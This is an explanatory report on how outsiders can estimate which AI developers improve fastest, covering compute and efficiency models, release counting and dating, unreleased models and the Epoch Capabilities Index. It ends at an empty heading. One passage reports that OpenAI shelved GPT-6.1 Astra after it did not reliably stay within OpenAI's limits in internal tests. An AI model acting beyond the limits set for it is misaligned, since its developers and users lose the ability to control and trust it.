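# Comparing how fast AI developers improve when their training methods and release histories are undisclosed

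## What is being compared and what outsiders can see

Many people want to know which AI developer is improving fastest. A developer here is any company or laboratory that trains and releases its own AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. These developers don't disclose most of the information that would answer the question, so outsiders work from public test scores, a handful of release dates for each developer and rough guesses at how much computing went into each model.

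A developer trains a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the large first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Post-training shapes what the model does well and can produce a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

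A release is the point at which people outside the company can use a model, though they seldom get a copy of it. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports from Stanford's yearly AI Index that the most common form of release in 2025 was an API and that developers rarely shared their training code. An API is an interface that lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Outsiders can still run such a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because one benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills, some groups combine many of them into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI.

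### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says one developer is beating another may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The simplest claim is that a developer is ahead now, meaning its best model scores higher than its rival's best. For example, *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, from The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's leading model had a 2.7 percent edge over Chinese models as of March 2026. A lead on one date doesn't show how fast either side is improving.

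One developer improves faster than another if it gains more capability per year, which it can do while still being behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was five ECI points below the best closed model. But by Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla compares two groups of developers, but the same pattern can occur between two individual companies.

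A developer that uses compute more efficiently gets more capability from the same number of operations. *3 Questions* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) describes a study of 809 language models in which Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson tried to separate the effects of raw compute, progress shared across the field, and advantages specific to one company. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the most capable models to scale alone, and find that proprietary techniques matter considerably more for less capable models. If that is right, a developer can lead the field without any special skill at turning compute into capability.

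Last, a developer's efficiency may be improving faster than its rivals'. This claim matters most to people who suspect that some companies' AI systems are speeding up those companies' own research, and it is the hardest to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data on such automation are mostly benchmark results, which may not reflect how much real research the systems are doing.

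### A simple model of scores

One equation is enough to keep the four claims apart:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute × efficiency)

Compute is measured in FLOP. Efficiency is a multiplier relative to a reference training method, so a developer with an efficiency of 4 gets as much from one operation as the reference method would get from four. The constant *b* is the number of points added by a tenfold increase in the product of compute and efficiency, and *a* only sets where the scale starts. Using a logarithm is a substantive assumption, because it means that each further tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

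The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the yearly change splits neatly in two:

slope = b × (yearly growth of log₁₀ compute + yearly growth of log₁₀ efficiency)

Alder and Birch are two invented developers, and in this example *b* is 10 and *a* is −120. Each starts with a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP at an efficiency of 1, which gives both a score of 130. Over the next year, Alder buys ten times the compute and keeps its methods the same. Birch uses the same compute as before but finds methods that make each operation ten times as effective. Both now score 140. Their slopes are identical at 10 points a year, so an outsider can't tell from the scores which developer bought more compute and which improved its methods.

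A forecast that extends both lines misses how the difference between Alder and Birch affects their later progress. If chips and electricity run short and Alder can't get another tenfold increase in compute, it stops improving. Birch, with the same shortage, continues to progress for as long as its researchers keep finding improvements. If Birch's methods leak, Alder can apply them to its 10²⁶ FLOP and jump to 150 almost immediately.

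With slightly messier numbers, the four claims come apart completely:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency today | 1 | 4 |
| Score today | 140 | 136 |
| Yearly growth of compute | 2× | 10× |
| Yearly growth of efficiency | 5× | 2× |
| Slope, points per year | 10 | 13 |

Alder is ahead of Birch, but Birch is improving faster and will draw level in about 16 months if nothing changes. Birch is also more efficient, although Alder's efficiency is growing faster. Supporters of either company could use these facts to make a truthful case for it.

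An outsider sees only the score row of that table, plus the slope once there have been a few releases. To get at efficiency one has to turn the equation round:

log₁₀ efficiency = (score − a) / b − log₁₀ compute

Outsiders infer efficiency by factoring out their estimate of compute, so any error in that estimate carries over to efficiency. If someone estimates Birch's compute at three times its true value, Birch's efficiency comes out at 1.3 instead of 4, which hides most of its advantage over Alder. Growth rates are a little less sensitive to such errors, because an error of the same factor at every release cancels out. But an error that changes between releases does not cancel, and in a short series it can easily look like a trend.

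The model also assumes that both developers have the same *b*, which may be false. Its "efficiency" term covers whatever the other terms don't explain. A high value may therefore reflect better algorithms and data, but it may also reflect post-training aimed at the kind of task in the benchmark, or test questions that leaked into the training data.

Anthropic does the same arithmetic for its own purposes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. A footnote works through a baseline year with 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate of progress would mean something like an 81-fold scaleup in a year. (On Alder and Birch's scale, that is about 19 points a year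 in place of 9.5.)

The policy requires both a doubling and a plausible case that the automation of research, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how much each factor contributed to its own rate of improvement. Even with full access to its own records, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) explains in its published log of changes that it meant a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve, but readers could take an earlier version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which need not double that rate.

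### What developers disclose and what they withhold

The fullest public record of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Amazon formed a middle group averaging 36, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14.

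Some of the fall from 58 comes from changes in scoring. The 2025 edition has new indicators and stricter requirements for several old ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises care in reading the drop for that reason. The list of companies also changed, and both of the lowest scorers were newcomers. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

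For comparing developers, which information is missing matters more than the average score. Wan and colleagues found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Training compute is needed to work out efficiency from a model's score. Developers that release downloadable weights may still disclose little. The three most influential in the index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 on it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

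Test results are better disclosed, though with gaps. Developers commonly publish a system card or model card describing how they tested a model and what they found. But Stanford HAI reports in *Transparency in AI is on the decline* that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues found that the evaluations companies do report often lack the detail others would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that part of a score, and part of the "efficiency" inferred from it, comes from test questions having been in the training data.

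Outsiders also can't tell from a new version number whether the developer pre-trained a new model or gave an old one another round of post-training. The pre-trained model underneath a product, called its base model, can stay the same through several releases. Anyone who counts each of those releases as a new pre-training run will get the compute wrong, and probably the rate of progress in methods too.

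Outsiders also can't tell from a release date when training ended. The delay between the two depends on safety testing, commercial timing and, lately, governments. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials were to approve access customer by customer in the meantime (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of pre-training for its next one from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders know about the change to the pre-training date because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about it. If he hadn't, a later release would have looked like slower progress.

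Outsiders know least about models that a developer uses internally but has not released. Anthropic's policy requires periodic risk reports, which must cover certain internal models if they pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2". But the policy allows Anthropic to redact details of its training methods, and outside reviewers who read the fuller version must not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

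### Who relies on these comparisons

The most consequential user of these comparisons may be Anthropic itself. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, changed this, and version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps the change.

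The relevant clause now applies if Anthropic has developed, or will soon develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A separate clause commits it to delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that neither clause covers, so it might pause without a lead, although the first commitment depends on having one.

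The clause may already matter in practice. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had changed its share-offering filing to state that it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development. Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes AI-written articles under human review, and it based this report on another organisation's account, so the evidence is weak until someone checks the filing. If the report is correct, whether Anthropic must delay under the clause depends on its competitors.

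Anthropic is as much an outsider to its competitors as everyone else. It admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgment. To find that no rival will "soon" have such a model, it needs to know how fast the rival is improving as well as its current level, and what models it hasn't released. The policy doesn't define a "significant" lead in months or points. *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, in Business Today, gives one hint of the scale, reporting that Amodei called six weeks a significant delay given the competition among American developers. An estimate of the lead that is uncertain by several months would be of little use on that scale.

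Governments have a similar interest and somewhat better prospects, since they can ask for information that companies will not publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on, among other things, how companies divide their compute between uses, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would protect commercial secrets but would do little to help anyone compare one developer with another.

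## Listing each developer's releases and dating them

To estimate how fast a developer is improving, an analyst needs dated scores for several of its models, and has to decide which models to include and what date to give each one. Most developers release only a few important models a year, so one or two of these decisions can change which developer seems to be improving faster.

### Which releases count

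Developers usually sell models in several sizes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came as Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. If a list mixes the sizes, the developer seems to get worse each time it releases a small model. Listing only the largest size avoids this, but it would have left Google with no entries in the summer of 2026, when it released four models from Flash, its fast and cheap range. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had not appeared by September, although the company's chief executive had promised it for June. Google's best model on the Intelligence Index, a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, was Gemini 3.8 Flash.

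A model's size name can also be a poor guide to its capability. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google presents Neon as the middle model of its range, between Carbon for the hardest projects and Hydrogen for quick everyday work. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Neon slightly above Carbon on capability. It is safer to choose models by score than by name, and to add one to the list when it outscores everything the same developer released before. A separate list can track how quickly cheap models improve.

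Version numbers have a similar problem, because each developer decides when to assign a new one. Sometimes a developer updates a model without changing its number. In 2025 Google replaced a May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an upgraded preview and said a stable version would follow in a couple of weeks. It said the upgrade gained 24 points on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Epoch AI labels its entry "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)" to show which version it means. DeepSeek puts the date in the name, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, one of the July 2026 releases that Willison (2026) lists.

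Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. They should be one entry on the list, though their scores may differ. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the safeguards redirected about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score of 64.9 therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance, and Mythos 5 would probably have scored a little higher.

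Previews that anyone can use belong on the list, because "preview" often means only that the developer may still change the model. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was formally a preview when it took first place on the Intelligence Index. If only chosen partners can use a preview, it is better to record it with a separate date for limited access.

### Which date to use

Each model has up to four useful dates: when training ended, when the developer's own staff began using it, when selected outsiders got access, and when everyone did. The end of training is the best of these for measuring how fast a developer improves, but developers rarely announce it. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* provides one of the few clues for a recent model, reporting that Gemini 4 was still in pre-training when Alphabet announced its second-quarter results. Google introduced Gemini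 4 Argon about ten weeks later. If Argon came from that run, Google finished pre-training and did all the post-training and safety testing in those ten weeks.

The general release date is the one outsiders can most often find. It comes after training ends, but this alters the slope of the graph only if the delay changes, since a constant delay moves every point to the right by the same amount.

Suppose that the invented developer Alder finishes training a model that scores 130 and, exactly a year later, finishes one that scores 140. Its real slope is 10 points a year. The apparent slope depends on how long each model waits:

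| Delay for first model | Delay for second model | Time between releases | Apparent slope, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 12 months | 10 |
| 2 months | 5 months | 15 months | 8 |
| 5 months | 2 months | 9 months | 13.3 |

If a developer finishes two models a year apart, waiting three months longer to release the second lowers the apparent slope by a fifth, and waiting three months less raises it by a third. Two equally fast developers could therefore seem to differ by a factor of 1.67 if one grew more careful about releases and the other less. The error is smaller over a longer series. If Alder gains 30 points in three years and its release delay grows by three months over that time, the apparent slope is 9.2 points per year instead of 10.

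Release delays changed in 2026, when White House restrictions kept GPT-5.6 from the public until July. Anthropic also withdrew earlier versions of Fable and Mythos because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). A withdrawn model's first release date still counts when calculating a slope, because the developer had the capability by then.

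A model can have one date for limited access and another for general access, and the two are easy to mix up. Google gave a limited group access to Argon on 30 September 2026 and widened access on 13 October, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. Its next model, Carbon, went to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The two models are 28 days apart whether we compare their limited releases or their general ones. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on 28 October that Argon's release was "just two weeks ago", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. He was apparently counting from Argon's general release to Carbon's limited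 one, which is 15 days. Using that interval instead of 28 days would nearly double the calculated rate of improvement between the two models.

The date of limited access is closer to the end of training than the date of general release, so it would be the better choice if it were always known, but often it isn't. For example, Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch on 9 November, but gives no starting date. A reasonable compromise is to use general release dates for every developer, then repeat the calculation with limited-access dates where they are known. If the order of the developers changes, the comparison isn't reliable.

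### Epoch AI's four ways of preparing a series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress across the field has sped up. To check that the answer doesn't depend on how it selects models, Epoch prepares the data in four ways:

- Record-setting releases: a model counts only if it scores strictly higher than every earlier one.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind count, and minor variants don't.
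- Daily best: every calendar day gets the highest score that any released model has reached so far, so the graph looks like a staircase.
- Interpolated daily best: straight lines between the record-setting releases replace the stairs.

Epoch designed these for the whole field, so for a single developer, the first should instead test whether a model beats that developer's own earlier models. The first four reasoning models in Epoch AI's series of records are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic was also releasing models in those months, but none of them appears in the series.

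Keeping only record scores biases the results upward, because scores contain random error and a score that is too high by chance is more likely to be a record. Suppose a developer releases four equally capable models and the error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average, whereas a single model's score would be right on average. A developer that goes from one release a year to four will therefore appear to improve slightly even if its models are no better. Using named releases avoids this bias, because a model's name doesn't depend on its later score on an outsider's test, but it lets the developer's numbering determine which releases count.

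Release frequency is a bigger problem for the daily best. A developer keeps improving its models in private between releases, while its public best stays flat. The longer the gap, the further the public best falls behind the private models.

Suppose a developer's capability rises by a steady 12 points a year, and each model it releases matches its capability that day. On 1 January it releases a model that scores 130, then releases nothing else that year. In the second year it releases a model at the start of each quarter, scoring 142, 145, 148 and 151, and the following January it releases one that scores 154. The best score among the models released so far, recorded daily, averages 130 in the first year and 146.5 in the second, a rise of 16.5 points. A straight line fitted to the daily values from those two years has a slope of 13.8 points a year. Both figures exceed the true rate of 12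 because the developer released more often in the second year.

With interpolation, the yearly averages are 136 and 148, so the slope is the correct 12. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for interpolating. But interpolation spreads a sudden jump over the months before it, including months when the developer may have had nothing better than its previous release. It also turns six releases into more than 700 daily values that are not independent measurements, so the usual formulas would greatly understate the margin of error.

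Epoch's main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data. This is reassuring for estimates of the whole field, which draw on many models. For a single developer with five or six releases, the four methods could easily give different answers, so it is worth running all of them.

### Models that never reach the list

All of these methods start from models that the public knows about and can use. Unreleased models bias a slope if the gap between the developer's best model and its best public one differs between the start and end of the series. The slope is too low if the gap is wider at the end, too high if it is wider at the start, and unaffected if it is the same at both.

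For example, a hypothetical developer, Birch, raises its best public score from 130 to 140 in a year. If Birch had no better unreleased model at the start of the year but has one at 144 by the end, its real gain is 14 points. If it started with an unreleased model at 134 and ends with no better unreleased model, its real gain is 6 points.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest real case of a gap. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, partners including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business had already been using it to find software vulnerabilities. The public got Claude Opus 4.7, which O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) describes as an intermediate step between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, reached the public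 on 9 June. A series of Anthropic's public models therefore understates the company's rate of improvement if it ends in May and overstates it if it begins then, because Anthropic had already made some of the apparent summer progress by April.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The gap is visible in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra. If the shelved model was better than GPT-6 Astra, as its number suggests, a series of releases that ends in October understates OpenAI's rate of improvement. A series that runs to GPT-6.2 Astra in November is missing a point in the middle,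 which hardly affects the overall slope unless the shelved model was stronger than its replacement.

The effect of leaving out Gemini 3.5 Pro is harder to judge. United Daily News (October 2026) reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* that Google shelved that model as well. If it was no better than the models Google already offered, leaving it out doesn't bias a series of Google's best models. If it was strong and Google held it back for another reason, Google's summer slope is too low and its autumn slope too high. Either way, a list of releases contains mostly training runs that worked, so the average jump between releases overstates the usual result of a training run.

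OpenAI also has an unreleased model, from which it published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Leaving this model out of the release list removes a point from the end of OpenAI's series, which makes its slope too low, at least in mathematics. It is unclear whether the omission matters for general capability, because a model can be exceptional at proofs and ordinary at office work.

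Outsiders know about these cases only because someone announced or leaked them, and a rival may have an equally strong model that nobody has mentioned. Adding a few points to OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores to correct for the known cases alone would favor the companies that talk most about their unreleased work.

### How many releases each developer has made

Some people count releases instead of using scores. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (20 June 2026) tests a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Mollick had suggested that if AI is helping to build better AI, the companies doing this should release products faster and faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be speeding up. SwiftAlerts counted major releases from the start of 2023 to mid-2026 and got 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek.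 It found that release rates rose at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at the other three, apart from a late increase at Google. It added that more money or a simple decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

SwiftAlerts' rule was to count distinct public flagship models and major new versions, and to exclude "point releases", small steps such as 4.7 to 4.8. But it gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as examples of what it counted, and both are point releases by number. It describes Meta's entries as Llama 1 through 4, which are only four whole-number versions, so its total of 7 for Meta must include some intermediate releases.

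SwiftAlerts also seems to omit two models. It lists no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, although Meta's reorganised laboratory released Muse Spark in the spring of 2026, as O'Reilly noted. Its Anthropic list stops at Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 came out eleven days before the article. Adding both models brings the totals to 14 for Anthropic and 8 for Meta.

Other counts use broader rules. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, an automatically generated analysis, covers 223 releases from ten developers. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts every variant released in the previous 180 days.

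| Count | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | early 2023 to mid-2026 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Keenable | June 2018 to July 2026 | 27 | 63 | 26 | 21 |
| LM Market Cap | 180 days to early November 2026 | 16 | 32 | 18 | 7 |

The periods differ between rows, so only the order within each row is comparable. Anthropic leads when only major models count. When every variant counts, including recent ones such as "GPT-6.1 Terra Pro", OpenAI has about twice as many releases as Anthropic. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, measures the average time between releases. Anthropic was slightly faster in 2026, at 29 days to OpenAI's 35, but slower in 2024, at 116 days to OpenAI's 103.

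The next table updates the list of main models to 20 November 2026. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (9to5Mac, September 2026), and the date for Opus 5.5 comes from *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, September 2026). InfoQ (2026) describes the staged release of GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates its successor. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's latest model.

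| Developer | Model | Limited access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | | 9 June |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | | July |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | | 22 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | some time earlier | 9 November |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | June | July |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | days later |
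| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | | 18 November |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | | by 3 September |

Adding these models to SwiftAlerts' original figures brings Anthropic to 18, OpenAI to 14 and Google to 11. Meta reaches at least 9, including the first Muse Spark. DeepSeek stays at 5 because its recent entries on the trackers are updates to its small Flash models. Counting only new whole-number generations would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google one each for the same months (Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4).

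In June, SwiftAlerts said Google was among the developers that were not speeding up, but by November Artificial Analysis was writing that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". Neon, the release that prompted this remark, improved only slightly on Carbon. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, since six releases a year that add 2 points each produce the same yearly gain as two that add 6. Of the 223 releases Keenable counted, only 27 took the outright lead on benchmarks.

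## Putting different developers' models on one scale

A dated list of releases is useful only if the models on it have comparable scores. Benchmark percentages provide these only briefly, if at all. Models of different ability can all score 0 percent on a hard benchmark or nearly 100 on an easy one, so a benchmark distinguishes models only in the middle of its range, which they pass through quickly.

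In an older table from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two and a half years later, scores 78 percent on the mock AIME and 10 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. GPT-4's GSM8K score leaves little room to measure Sonnet 4.5's improvement, and FrontierMath is too hard to measure GPT-4's starting level. Two models can also score the same on one test but differ in overall ability. GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both score 91 percent on GSM8K, but the ECI, which also uses their other results, puts GPT-4o mini six points ahead.

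### From percentages to an index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. They began with about the simplest rule available: a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, except that it can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. Rounding off the two corners gives an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

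expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent, and α determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a steepness of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near its own difficulty, but it stops being informative sooner.

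Turning the equation round gives capability from a score *p*:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

This is enough to compare two models that have only one benchmark in common. Suppose Alder and Birch have each released a model, with these results:

| | Easy | Shared | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 88% | 50% | not run | 69% |
| Birch's model | not run | 73% | 38% | 55.5% |

Alder's average is well above Birch's only because Birch's model took a harder set of tests. To see this, suppose all three benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1, and set the difficulty of Shared at 140. Alder's model scored 50 percent on Shared, so it is also at 140. Birch's model scored 73 percent, which puts it ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1, or about 10 points, higher, at 150. Given the remaining scores, Easy must have a difficulty of about 120, since a model at 140 scored 88 percent on it, and Hard must have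 a difficulty of about 155.

The comparison depends entirely on Shared. If some of its questions had leaked into Birch's training data and raised Birch's score on Shared from 73 to 78 percent, Birch's lead would grow from 10 points to 12.7. Birch's result on Hard can't be used to correct this error, because no other model has taken Hard, and the calculation would assign Hard a higher difficulty. The example also uses assumed steepness values, since four scores can't determine two capabilities, three difficulties and three steepnesses.

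With many models and benchmarks, a computer can search for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch's current rule is stricter in one respect because it requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent for each model, after adjustment for things like guessing.

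### What fixes the scale, and why old scores move

The equation doesn't determine how big a point is or where zero lies, so whoever fits it has to choose both. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 50 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch stretches and shifts the fitted values so that the same two models are at 130 and 150.

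One unit in the paper therefore equals about 24 ECI points. By the paper's estimate, record-setting models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

Stretching the scale uniformly can't change which developer is improving faster. If every gap grows by 5 percent, so does every slope, and the ratio between two developers' slopes stays the same.

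New data can change it, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together. Suppose Cedar, a third invented developer, releases a model that scores 50 percent on Shared and 27 percent on Hard. Its result on Shared implies a capability of 140, but its result on Hard implies 145. A simple fit would spread this disagreement evenly over the four scores involved, which are Birch's and Cedar's results on Shared and Hard. The difficulty of Hard then falls from 155 to 152.5, and Birch's model drops from 150 to 148.75, although nobody has retested it. Alder's stays at 140, so Birch's lead shrinks too. (Epoch's real fit gives scores different weights, but the effect is the same in kind.)

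Such shifts are usually small, but not always negligible. The older Epoch table lists OpenAI's o1 at 140.8, and later editions list it at 142.3 and 142.7. Changes of method may account for some of the difference. At 13 points a year, two points is nearly two months of progress, so it is a bad idea to compare one developer's scores from an old edition with a rival's from a new one.

### What the intervals cover

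Epoch uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and steepness instead of a single best set. A model's published ECI is the average of the plausible values for its capability, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying inside this interval.

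The intervals widen when too few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models. Epoch AI assumes that the typical error in a score is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's noise for a model that scores 50 percent. The error in the percentage shrinks near the top, but the curve flattens even faster. Dividing by the steepness of the curve at that point, which is αp(1 − p), converts the error into ECI points:

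error in ECI points = 2σ / (α√(p(1 − p)))

With σ at 5 percentage points and α at 0.1, one benchmark locates a model this precisely:

| Model's score | Typical error, ECI points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10.1 |

If the model scored 50 percent on four independent benchmarks, the error would fall to 1 point. If it scored 50 percent on only one of them and 99 percent on the other three, the error would be 1.9 points, barely lower than with the first benchmark alone.

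Adding a very hard benchmark is of limited help at first, because its difficulty is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks, since most models scored close to zero on them. If so, the first model to do well on such a benchmark would get too high a capability estimate, and its developer would seem to have improved more than it did. Later results from other models should correct this.

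The intervals leave out several sources of uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The intervals also don't account for leaked test questions or the possibility that one number is too simple to describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, so a different choice of benchmarks could move Anthropic relative to Google. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, because the fit uses one overall score per benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions.

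To get an interval for the gap between two models, one subtracts their capabilities within each set of plausible values and measures the spread of the differences. Checking whether the models' own intervals overlap isn't enough. If both models took the same hard benchmark and its difficulty is uncertain, their estimated capabilities rise and fall together across the plausible values, so the gap may be known more precisely than either capability.

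### The dispute over units

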